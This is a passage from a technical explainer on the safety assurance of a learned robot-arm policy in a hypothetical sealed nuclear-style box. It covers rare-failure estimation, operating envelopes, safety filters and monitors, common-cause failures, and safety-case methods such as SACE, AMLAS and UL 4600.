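$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of pots in service have a dent, and the team uses dented pots in half of 200 trials. Twenty dented pots slip and no others do. Each slip has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 20 × 0.02/200 = 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 10,000 carries to see 20 slips.

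The estimate depends on the figure of 1% being right. If 3% of pots in service have a dent, the true rate is 0.6%. The method is also fragile because undented pots made up a smaller share of the tests than they do of pots in service. A single slip by an undented pot would have a weight of 1.98 and would raise the estimate from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

He and colleagues used the method on a real arm that puts a banana on a plate. They trained a small network on 99 earlier episodes to judge which starting positions were risky, then ran 50 trials that favoured the risky ones. The estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original policy (95% interval 6.22–16.72%) and 3.72% for an improved system (1.31–6.63%). With 50 ordinary trials and five or six failures, the Wilson interval would have been 17 or 18 points wide, so the method seems to have made the estimate more precise.

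The intervals may still be too narrow, because the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. He and colleagues also caution that their pool of candidate positions may not match the conditions a robot meets in use.

Simulation can be used to study much lower failure rates. He and colleagues estimated that a simulated four-legged robot failed in 3.58 of 10,000 attempts, so ordinary sampling would produce about one failure in every 2,800 attempts. But this is the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate in the real world may differ. Badithela and colleagues make this criticism of similar work on self-driving cars, where the real mix of conditions is hard to model.

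### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's driverless cars have far more exposure than any robot arm in these studies. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's calculation that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

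With 185 crashes, chance alone would leave the rate uncertain by only about 14% either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the human figure is a fair comparison, and Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless cars had much lower crash rates in both analyses, though the size of the reduction differs.

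Deaths are much harder to assess, even with Waymo's mileage. By the classical calculation, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers, slightly more than Waymo's total.

One robot arm would need about a thousand years to complete 271 million two-minute rollouts. A thousand identical sealed boxes, each handling 20 pots a day, would make 30,000 carries in a day and a half, but the pots would contain real powder. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on limiting this kind of risk with self-driving cars by deploying them in stages. The operator starts small and expands only when the clean record supports a claim about the next limited stretch of operation.

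## Setting and enforcing the operating envelope

Clean rollouts are evidence only about the conditions the team tested, so the team has to write those conditions down and keep the arm from working outside them. Adelard calls the permitted conditions the operational envelope and places it inside two larger regions, one where the robot is safe and one where it does its job well. These regions can differ. An arm that stays still in dim light because it can't find any pots is safe but gets no work done, and one that hurries pots past the glass may do its job well but put people or property at risk.

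### Road-vehicle domains and the operational domain model

Makers of self-driving cars call the envelope an operational design domain. ISO 34503 (2023) specifies a format for describing these domains, with categories that include road type, junctions, weather, lighting and traffic. Sensors often determine the limits. For example, *Defining the operating environment* (Hawkins) mentions cameras that work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight.

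These categories don't fit a sealed box. More basically, Osborne and Hawkins's *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* points out that definitions of the term disagree. The six it quotes range from everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road to the domain in which it can operate safely. Some writers also include limits on the vehicle's own behaviour, which Osborne and Hawkins would list as safety requirements.

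One proposal is an operational domain model that suits any autonomous system. It covers when and for how long the system operates, any prohibited zones, the environment and the objects in it. Engineers describe the robot's abilities and tasks separately, then analyse the domain, abilities and tasks together, because a failed sensor may be dangerous in one task and harmless in another.

The model starts out rough, and engineers add detail only where the safety analysis shows that it matters. For an office delivery robot, the difficult objects included a cardboard box, a chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light. The engineers could then specify which sensors the robot needs in the dark without cataloguing all the furniture in the building.

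### An envelope for the sealed box

All the numbers in this envelope are invented. It lists the surroundings and the arm's own movements together because operators have to check both.

| Factor | Permitted in service | Measured by | Margin | Action on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Steel pots of the tested type, weighing 4.7–5.3 newtons | Tag reader and a scale under each socket | Trials covered 4.5–5.5 newtons | Leave the pot in its socket |
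| Positions | Pot within 3 mm of the socket's centre | Separate measuring camera | Grasps often failed at 4 mm | Don't start, and call a technician |
| Lighting | 400–800 lux at the tray | Light meter | Grasps often failed at 300 lux | Put the pot down in a reduced mode, then stop |
| Speed | 200 mm per second, or 50 near the port | Joint sensors connected to a separate controller | The arm could still stop in time at 250 and 70 | The separate controller slows the arm |
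| Force | 20 newtons on the port's seal | Force sensor in the port | Seals showed damage at 40 newtons | Stop pushing and back out |
| Instructions | One of three buttons | Command code | No free text reaches the policy | Ignore the command |
| People | Nobody within 500 mm of the port's outer side during a descent | Laser scanner | The scanner reacts at 700 mm | Don't start the descent, or back out |
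| Equipment | Approved model and settings, clean wrist camera, finger pads used for under 2,000 carries | Software check, test photograph and counter | Pads still gripped well after 2,500 carries | Don't start |

A margin has to cover the sensor's error and whatever happens before the arm responds. If an arm moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react, brakes at a rate $a$ and misjudges its position by up to $e$, it needs a clearance of

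$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

An arm moving at 200 mm/s needs 45 mm to stop short of the glass, assuming a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 1,000 mm/s² and a position error of 5 mm. At 50 mm/s, it needs about 11 mm.

The team may not be able to measure the quantity it cares about. The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems describes a car that may operate only up to a certain rainfall. The car has no rain gauge, so it treats the limit as reached when its automatic wipers switch to rapid. This is safe because the wipers switch at a lower rainfall than the limit. Osborne and Hawkins recommend measuring the condition that causes the trouble, such as a blocked lens, rather than rain that might block it.

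A reading that hovers around a limit can make a robot switch repeatedly between modes. The York guidance suggests making it easier to leave the envelope than to re-enter it. For instance, if the arm stops when the light drops to 400 lux, it might need a full minute above 430 lux before it can restart.

### Finding the boundary and the bad corners

To set a limit, the team can change one factor in steps and run trials at each step. Suppose the arm succeeds in 40 of 40 trials at 400 lux, 36 at 300 and 22 at 200 (invented results). The limit should be above 300 lux, but even at 400 lux, 40 successes don't rule out a failure rate of 7%. Extra trials are most useful near the proposed limit, because 200 lux is clearly too dark. The team should also test between 400 and 800 lux, because the arm could succeed at both settings and still fail between them.

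Two changes that each do little harm alone can cause frequent failures together if they use up the same margin. In another invented case, a grasp fails if the gripper is more than 5 mm off, and its error varies with a standard deviation of 1 mm. At 400 lux, the policy misjudges the pot's position by 3 mm on average. If the pot sits 3 mm off centre, the gripper also misses by 3 mm on average, because the policy has partly memorised where the sockets are. With either problem alone, 97.7% of grasps succeed. If both push the gripper the same way, the average error is 6 mm and only 16% succeed, whereas multiplying the two separate success rates would have predicted 95%.

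The envelope in the table permits this combination. If it occurs in 1% of carries and the arm succeeds in 99% of the others, the overall success rate is 98.2%, above the team's 95% target. A trial on 300 random layouts would produce five or six failures, and the team might not notice that two or three share a cause.

The team could allow pots to be 3 mm off centre only when the light is above 600 lux. But conditional limits are harder to check, and the York guidance lists complicated boundaries among the reasons systems fail to recognise that they have left their domain. In the sealed box it would be simpler to require 600 lux at all times, since brighter lamps cost little.

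Eight factors, each with a high and a low limit, give 256 combinations of limits, which is too many for real trials. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of factors at all four combinations of their limits. But testing pairs can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, the office robot of Osborne and Hawkins becomes effectively blind if the light falls to 11 lux or less, the lighting fails and its infrared camera breaks down.

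### Barriers, speed and force

The arm can still cross a written limit, so something has to enforce the limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding the AI with several layers of simpler systems.

Physical barriers depend least on software. A mechanical stop on the arm's base joint can keep the gripper away from the windows whatever the policy commands. Adelard accepts physical constraints as a way to show that all of an AI component's possible outputs are safe, provided the robot can't cause a hazard within those constraints. The arm in the box can still cause one, because it has to reach the port. Better fixtures can also replace a difficult check. For example, it may be easier to install extra lamps and a light meter than to build software that judges whether an image is bright enough.

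Speed limits reduce the damage from a collision. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 200 to 50 mm per second cuts the energy by a factor of 16. But a slow arm can still press hard, so the seal needs its own force limit.

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to OEM Magazine. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, and European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it. Part 2 covers the complete installation, with clauses on restricting the robot's space, monitoring its speed, checking that a stopped robot stays still, and normal, protective and emergency stops.

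Part 2 now also contains the rules for people who work close to robots. According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, these cover guiding the arm by hand, monitoring the robot's speed and its distance from the person to keep them safely apart, and limiting the robot's power and force. The new edition also has lighter control requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

Meeting the ISO standard wouldn't show that the sealed box is safe. The standard doesn't cover hazards that arise in nuclear environments or from handling inherently dangerous loads, such as acids or radiating materials. Even a very weak arm could spill hazardous powder, and a force that wouldn't injure a person might still damage the port's seal. The team can use the standard for the arm's stopping and speed functions but has to derive force limits from tests of the seal, the pots and the windows.

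### Filters that alter commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only if it would bring the arm too close to something. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one for vision-language-action models. A separate vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, other software locates it with depth cameras, and the filter treats the obstacle and the robot's hand as two ellipsoids. If $h$ is the gap between them and $\dot h$ is how fast it changes, the filter selects

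$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h$$

This is the command closest to the policy's own command that doesn't close the gap too quickly. The hand may approach at up to 500 mm per second when the gap is 50 mm, and at up to 50 mm per second when it is 5 mm. In theory the gap shrinks but never reaches zero. But if the arm kept moving at the permitted speed for 0.1 seconds before the next correction took effect, it would use up the whole gap, so a system that takes longer to correct needs a factor smaller than 10.

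Hu and colleagues tested the filter with the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

| Movements allowed | No collision, without filter | No collision, with filter | Task success, without filter | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the hand | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Shifting and turning the hand | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

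The filter cut the number of episodes with a collision by about 73% in the first row and 62% in the second, which suggests a miss rate of roughly 27–38%. The results don't show how often it altered a harmless command. Each correction took only 0.356 milliseconds, so computing time was not the problem. Hu and colleagues proved that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both, but the software sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or made it too small. The filter also protected only the hand, so other parts of the arm could still collide.

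Avoiding a collision sometimes left the arm higher than in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically. On the longest tasks, when the hand could also turn, the success rate was 54.3% without the filter and 46.3% with it. Hu and colleagues tried the filter on a real arm in two tasks, but they show the results on video and don't give collision rates.

A filter should work better in the sealed box, where the windows and the port never move. The team can measure their positions once and give them to the filter, which then needs only the joint sensors to calculate the gap. The calculation should cover the whole arm and the pot in the gripper.

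A distance filter doesn't check whether a movement makes sense. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove without colliding with anything. The paper proposes one gate that screens the robot's plans and another that filters its movements. At the port, the first gate could be a switch that blocks the descent while a container is still inside. A filter that only limits speed near the port would let the arm lower a pot slowly onto that container.

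### Detecting unfamiliar images and developing failures

Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor, which check the surroundings, the AI component's internal state, or its outputs. A light meter is a simple way to check the surroundings, and a speed limit is a simple check on outputs. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, for example by measuring how far a new camera image is from the most similar training images. Other monitors use a confidence value from the policy, or check whether its output stays the same when the image changes slightly.

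*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that autonomous systems need out-of-distribution detection because their surroundings change during their lifetime. Adelard, however, advises against relying heavily on it at present. A detector built from the training data has many of the same weaknesses as the policy, and a confidence value isn't a probability that can be used in a reliability calculation. Adelard's caution seems right for the sealed box, where a detector could flag a harmless new scratch on the tray and miss a blocked port that looks much like a clear one.

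Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. As an invented example, suppose a detector scores 20 images per carry. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for familiar images and 3 for hazardous ones.

| Alarm above | False alarms per image | Harmless carries interrupted | Hazardous images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 88% | 4% |
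| 2.33 | 1% | 18% | 25% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 1% | 61% |

The third column assumes independent images. In practice, false alarms would cluster because successive images are similar, so they would interrupt fewer carries than the column shows. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms further but, at 10 images a second, would add a delay of 0.2 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 200 mm per second travels 40 mm, nearly the whole clearance at the window.

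Simple sensors can catch some developing failures sooner. If the load on the gripper drops while the pot is in the air, the pot is probably slipping or has touched something. The arm can then lower the pot at once, without checking whether the image looks familiar.

### Human approval

Adelard considers it most realistic for nuclear uses of AI to involve a person in all decisions, or at least the key ones. For the sealed box, a supervisor could approve each lift and each descent while the arm is still, which would mean 40 approvals a day for 20 pots. The supervisor would have time to look at the port, which is far easier than stopping a moving arm within a second. But approval can become a habit, and a supervisor who relies on the policy's camera will also miss whatever that camera misses.

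### When one fault defeats two layers

Suppose the policy gives a hazardous command once in 1,000 carries, and a monitor misses 1 in 100 of those commands (these figures are also invented). If the misses are unrelated to what caused the commands, a hazardous command gets through once in 100,000 carries.

Now suppose that 10% of the hazardous commands come from a fault in perception, such as powder on a lens, that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and 1 in 100 of the rest. If $q$ is the rate of hazardous commands, $\beta$ the share with a common cause and $m$ the miss rate for the others, the rate that gets through is

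$$q\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m] = 0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx \frac{1.1}{10{,}000}$$

This is eleven times the rate for independent failures. At 5,000 carries a year, the arm would carry out an unstopped hazardous command about once every two years instead of once every 20 years. A better monitor, with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, would hardly help, because the overall rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. Reducing the common-cause share from 10% to 1% would lower it to 2 in 100,000.

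When backup systems fail in the same way as the primary ones, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, give the 2003 blackout in North America as an example. They also report that separately designed programs usually bring much less benefit than they would if they failed independently, partly because different developers make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. They advise measuring the correlation between failures wherever possible.

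*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends checking whether a sensor and its guard rely on similar input data. In the sealed box, a monitor that uses the joint sensors and a switch in the port would keep working if powder covered the cameras, but it could share with the rest of the system a power supply or a wrong measurement of the window's position. The team should stage hazardous commands with a dirty lens, a frozen image and a failed power supply. If it tests the monitor only with working cameras, it may measure a miss rate of 1 in 100 and never discover that one fault can make the monitor and the rest of the system fail together.

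### Stopping with a pot in the gripper

A monitor also needs a safe response. An empty arm above the tray can stop. If the arm stops while holding a pot in the air, a pot that is slipping may fall, and if the power fails and the gripper opens, the pot will fall. A pot stuck halfway into the port may prevent the port from closing. The right response therefore depends on the stage of the task, as in this invented plan.

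| Stage | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Gripper empty | Stop |
| Pot gripped but still in its socket | Stop and open the gripper |
| Pot in the air | Lower it slowly onto the nearest padded rest, then stop |
| Pot partly in the port | Back out if the force stays below 20 newtons, otherwise hold still and call a technician |
| Power lost | Springs keep the gripper closed and brakes hold the joints |

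Carrying pots low also helps. A pot weighing 5 newtons hits the floor with 1.5 joules of energy after a fall of 300 mm, but only 0.1 joules after 20 mm.

A programmed routine should carry out these movements without using the policy, which may have caused the problem. Handing control to a person can also be unsafe. The York guidance describes a self-steering ship that might hand control to its crew when they aren't ready.

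A robot can respond to some problems by switching to a reduced mode instead of stopping completely. Osborne and Hawkins define a smaller domain in which a robot can continue with limited abilities after a fault or a change in its surroundings. If one lamp fails in the sealed box, the arm could finish its carry at 50 mm per second along a programmed route and then not pick up another pot. If the joint sensors also fail, the arm can't follow the route reliably, so it should brake and hold the pot where it is.

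Osborne and Hawkins also call for a second check that the response has happened. A separate speed sensor could confirm that the arm has slowed to 50 mm per second, and apply the brakes if it hasn't. After any stop, a person should check the box before the policy takes over again. The York guidance says a system that has left its domain and stopped operating autonomously should never start again by itself while it is still outside it.

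## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

The team with the sealed box now has a list of hazardous scenarios, trial results, bounds on rare events and a written envelope that a separate controller enforces. It still has to explain, in steps a sceptical reader can check, why these together show that people outside the box are safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm cannot break a window". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a report of impact tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this case, it might be that the testers drove the arm at full speed into the same type of glass, with the heaviest permitted pot in its gripper. Writing the argument down exposes gaps. For example, a reader might ask whether glass that has been in the box for ten years is as strong as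 the new pane used in the test.

Goal structuring notation presents the same reasoning as a diagram. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its main symbols. The top claim, called a goal, is in a rectangle. A strategy box below it explains how the goal divides into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a circle that names the evidence. Boxes at the side give the context, the assumptions and the reasons for choosing a strategy. A small diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

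Hawkins and colleagues also use black squares to mark places where the reader needs a separate reason for confidence. One marks the list of hazardous scenarios, because the main argument shows only that the arm deals safely with every scenario on the list. A second argument has to show that the list is good enough.

Safety engineers often start from a pattern, a ready-made diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't apply can be dangerous. If the team copied its window argument from a box with thicker glass, the diagram would look complete, but its conclusion could be wrong.

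### The eight stages of SACE

SACE, the York method that the panel's decision analysis came from, covers the whole robot. Its top claim is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its life. The argument has two parts, one for operation within the defined context and one for operation outside it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | What the team does | Example for the sealed box |
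|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describes the robot's abilities, surroundings and tasks | The arm carries pots but doesn't load the tray |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyses the robot's decisions | The arm lowers a pot into a blocked port |
| 3. Safe operating concept | States how the whole system must behave | The arm shall not descend while a container blocks the port |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides each requirement among the parts | A switch in the port shall report a container within 0.1 seconds |
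| 5. Design | Justifies the chosen design | The switch connects to the separate controller, not to the policy |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design has created | Powder jams the switch in the "clear" position |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Plans how the robot recognises the boundary and stays safe | A lamp fails while a pot is in the air |
| 8. Verification | Checks the parts and the whole system | Technicians stage descents onto a blocked port |

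The team goes back and forth between the stages. The jammed switch, for example, is a new hazardous scenario, so the team adds it to the list from stage 2. It may also lead to a new requirement, such as a second switch of a different type.

Stage 4 repeats at every level of the design, and a requirement's purpose can be lost as it is broken down into more detailed requirements. Suppose the switch does report a container within 0.1 seconds, but the controller reads the switch only before a descent begins. Every part meets its own requirement, but the arm can still push a pot onto a container that arrives during the descent. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want an explanation of why the detailed requirements achieve the original aim, not just a database link between the two.

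SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, because that depends on law, ethics and how much risk people will accept. It also covers only work done before deployment, so a team could follow all eight stages and deploy a robot with a sound safety case, but have no procedure for handling the first retrained model.

### Where AMLAS and UL 4600 fit

When engineers following SACE come to a component built with machine learning, they switch to its companion, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, turning system requirements into machine-learning requirements, justifying the data, justifying the training, verifying the model, and checking it inside the finished system.

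Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because it depends on how the system uses the output. In one of their examples, a self-driving car on a motorway correctly reads a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, but it misjudges where the sign is and stops on the main carriageway. The car would still pass a test that scored only how well it reads signs.

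AMLAS is meant mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, and not for generative models. It partly fits a policy trained by behavioural cloning, because the demonstrations are labelled examples and the team can document who recorded them and which pots they include. But a vision-language-action model also learned from a huge collection of images and text that the team probably can't inspect, and many policies generate their movements by diffusion, which is a generative method. The verification stage also needs real rollouts, because tests on stored images don't show how errors compound as the robot moves.

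UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, written with self-driving vehicles in mind. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case has to address.

| | SACE | AMLAS | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Stages and argument patterns | Stages and argument patterns | Lists of topics, plus independent assessment |
| Covers | The whole robot, up to deployment | One machine-learning component | The whole product, including operation and maintenance |
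| Best use for the box | Building the argument | Organising the evidence about the policy | Finding topics that the team forgot |

Mulvana and colleagues considered UL 4600 for the RAICo glovebox but chose SACE, partly because they wanted a method that wasn't biased towards one industry. The sealed-box team could build its case with SACE and AMLAS, then use UL 4600's lists to check for omissions, especially in maintenance.

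### Four claims for the sealed box

The table shows part of an invented case. A finding that would defeat a claim is called a defeater.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** when the arm handles tested steel pots in this building, the risk of powder reaching people is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | The three claims below, the hazard list, tests of the windows and seal, and a comparison with other ways of doing the job | The list includes every important route to a breach | A dropped pot could crack the housing of the air filter, which nobody had listed |
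| **Envelope:** the arm starts a carry only in permitted conditions, and puts the pot down safely if they change | Sensor calibrations, trials at the limits and staged exits from the envelope | The sensors measure the conditions that matter | The light meter reads 500 lux while a shadow covers the pots |
| **Policy:** within the envelope, the current checkpoint places at least 95% of pots without breaking a safety rule | 300 rollouts on random layouts, with a second person checking every video | Trays in service resemble the trays in the trials | The service log shows 20 failures in the last 200 carries |
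| **Monitor:** the separate controller stops the arm before it reaches a window or overloads the seal, whatever the policy commands | Staged hazardous commands, including some with a dirty lens or a failed power supply, and an independent check of the controller | No single fault causes a hazardous command and disables the controller | A dip in the power supply makes the policy's computer and the controller restart together |

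Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false. If the arm fails in 20 of 200 carries, a true success rate of 95% is hard to believe. Others only remove the reason for believing a claim. If the team learns that a technician wiped every dummy pot before the trials, the arm might still cope with dusty pots, but the 300 rollouts are no longer evidence that it does.

Writing the defeaters down in advance also helps the team decide what to watch. They could check for the shadow with a second light meter at the other end of the tray, and for the power dip with a test that takes an afternoon.

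### Why a success rate cannot carry the top claim

Suppose the arm places 294 of 300 pots safely, or 98%, with a Wilson interval of 95.7–99.1%. This result is good evidence for the policy claim but provides almost no evidence about a breach.

The success rate doesn't show whether any of the six failures was a blow to the window, and even 300 rollouts without a contact would be consistent with dozens of contacts a year. The trials took place inside the envelope, so they don't show what happens when a lamp fails. The success rate also doesn't measure the strength of the glass.

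An arm that places only 60% of pots could still be safe if it had no way of damaging the box it works in. A high success rate is therefore neither enough for the top claim nor strictly necessary.

How often the policy heads for a window still matters to the safety case, because it determines how often the monitor has to step in. At 5,000 carries a year, if the policy heads for a window once in 1,000 carries, the monitor has to step in about five times a year. If it does so once in 20, the monitor has to step in 250 times, roughly once every working day. Each intervention is another chance for the monitor to fail, and each one leaves the arm holding a pot in an awkward place.

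### Production excellence and independent checks

In UK nuclear assurance, a computer-based safety system is expected to have two kinds of support. The first, production excellence, means showing good practice at every step from the first specification to final commissioning. The second, independent confidence-building measures, means a thorough assessment of the finished system by people who didn't build it. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) mentions statistical testing and static analysis, which uses software to examine the code without running it.

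Adelard finds that AI weakens both. Production excellence needs an agreed idea of good practice, but AI development is often experimental, and any written standard may soon be out of date. More fundamentally, good practice works by letting each step catch the mistakes of the step before. A reviewer can spot a missing check in ordinary code by comparing the code with its design, but can't check the numbers inside a trained network this way. A team could therefore follow a standard perfectly and still catch few of the errors that matter.

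Independent assessors face the same problem. They can use static analysis to show that the program running the network won't crash, but not to predict where the arm will move. Often they can only test the trained model by giving it inputs and checking its outputs, and there are far too many possible camera images to test them all.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. Using AI may still be justified. British law requires operators to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, and in some cases AI may remove more danger than it adds, provided the remaining risk is tolerable.

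The team has to compare the arm with the best alternative, though. The arm may well be safer than people working through gloves, but if a programmed routine with tapered sockets could do the same job, the team would have to explain why it needs a learned policy.

For the sealed box, it makes sense to put the monitor through both legs as usual, since it is simple enough for engineers to specify and check. The evidence about the policy then supports a modest claim about how often the monitor has to act.

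### Two ways to protect a nuclear pond

Anderson and Dennis worked out a similar idea for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The boat uses machine learning to recognise objects and perhaps to plan its route. Their example focuses on the hazard of a collision with the pond's structure or contents, and assumes that a collision would expose someone to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation. They offer two ways to prevent a collision, neither of which makes a safety claim for the machine learning.

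The first is a ring of whiskers around the boat. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The design is crude because the boat can't steer round the obstacle, but engineers can analyse a switch and a relay very thoroughly. Anderson and Dennis still want a minimal claim about how rarely the boat sets off the whiskers, since constant use would wear out the parts and tempt operators to disable the whiskers.

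The second lets the boat take evasive action. An ultrasonic or laser sensor, independent of the machine learning, detects obstacles. The boat responds if either this sensor or the image classifier reports one, so the classifier can't cancel the sensor's warning. A program made of explicit rules then chooses how to avoid the obstacle. Because the rules are explicit, a technique called model checking can search the situations they lead to for any in which the boat fails to react properly.

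In 2023, Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that operators could use the whiskers straight away. The second method needed better tools, because the available software was academic and relied on Java. They also knew of no tool that could check the timing of the actual program, so they proposed a separate timer that would stop the boat if it reacted too late.

The whiskers could be adapted fairly easily for the sealed box. A contact strip in front of each window could cut power to the motors, as long as the brakes and gripper springs still held the pot. The strip would have to stand at least 45 mm from the glass, the clearance the arm needs at full speed. But the boat's safety case also relies on collisions having fairly mild consequences. A breach of the box could be much worse, in which case one strip would not be enough protection.

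### What the 2026 sandbox found

The ONR sandbox report of April 2026 describes how regulators and companies tried out such arguments on AI that analyses images. Their mock safety case made three claims: the requirements are good enough, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. The third claim addresses the gap that SACE leaves after deployment.

In the weld project, AI would sort X-ray images of welds into clear and defective. A radiographer would review every weld with a serious defect and only a sample of the rest. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. A small test could demonstrate this, since detecting 29 defects out of 29 would be enough if they were a random sample of those in service. The training and test sets contained only images with defects, so the test can't show how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

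A waste-sorting project is closer to robotics. AI would pick out particular items by sight, a job that people now do by hand. It detects about 80% of them, and a conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of the items the AI has identified. The current manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place, and the operators want to keep that record.

The gamma check is a good example of a simple system backing up a learned one. However, if it examines only the items that the AI has picked out, it can correct false alarms but can't catch the one item in five that the AI misses. The safety case would need another check for those. The sealed-box team should ask whether every monitor covers all the dangerous cases or only those that the policy has already detected.

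ONR and its partners found no fundamental reason why these projects would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging, but the projects were early concepts, the finding is not an approval, and the report isn't a formal regulatory position. None of the projects involved a learned policy moving a robot arm.

Together, the two nuclear examples suggest that a team should first look for a simple guard that works however badly the AI behaves, such as the whiskers. If no guard can cover everything, the team can give the AI a limited job and have a conventional instrument or a person check the result. Relying on the learned policy itself to prevent serious harm has the weakest support today.

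### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Critics of safety cases point out that the people who write one usually want the system to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

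Another complaint is false precision. Suppose the top claim needs four supporting claims, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, multiplying gives 81.5% confidence in the top claim. If all four doubts have the same cause, the figure is 95%, and in the worst case it is 80%. Reporting only "81.5%" hides the unchecked assumption that the doubts are unrelated. None of these figures accounts for a supporting claim that is missing from the argument.

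There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and this is the hardest criticism of them to answer. Paterson and colleagues cite their use in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power as a success. Wide use shows that regulators find safety cases helpful, but these industries also have inspections, training and accident investigations, so it doesn't show that safety cases prevent harm.

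Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021, responds to the first two complaints. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its three views of a case. The positive view sets out why the claims hold, the negative view the defeaters, and a third view covers the remaining risk and confidence. The argument has to be logically valid and withstand challenge, so a high confidence figure can't make up for a gap in the reasoning.

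Having different people write the negative view should help with confirmation bias, since the engineer who designed the monitor is unlikely to be the best person to imagine how it fails. For the sealed box, the team could pay an outside engineer to spend a week looking for defeaters, and record each one along with the team's answer.

Barrett and colleagues worry that a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understood the system. Writing one used to require that understanding, but companies are now in more of a hurry, and AI can generate a coherent document that no one at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues propose assessing the understanding itself.

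The first of their method's two parts examines whether the argument is coherent, supported by facts and consistent with outside knowledge, and whether its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. Treating a fixed policy's failures as random is one such simplification. It is accurate enough for estimating how often the robot drops pots in normal service, but quite wrong when an attacker can recreate a layout that causes failure.

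The second part is a statement by the decision-maker, with tests of whether they can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the case, and predict what the system will do. The statement also lists what they don't understand and whether that matters. At the sealed box, the site manager might have to predict in writing what the arm will do when the power dips with a pot halfway into the port. A technician would then test the prediction by staging the power dip with a dummy pot. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to postpone the decision.

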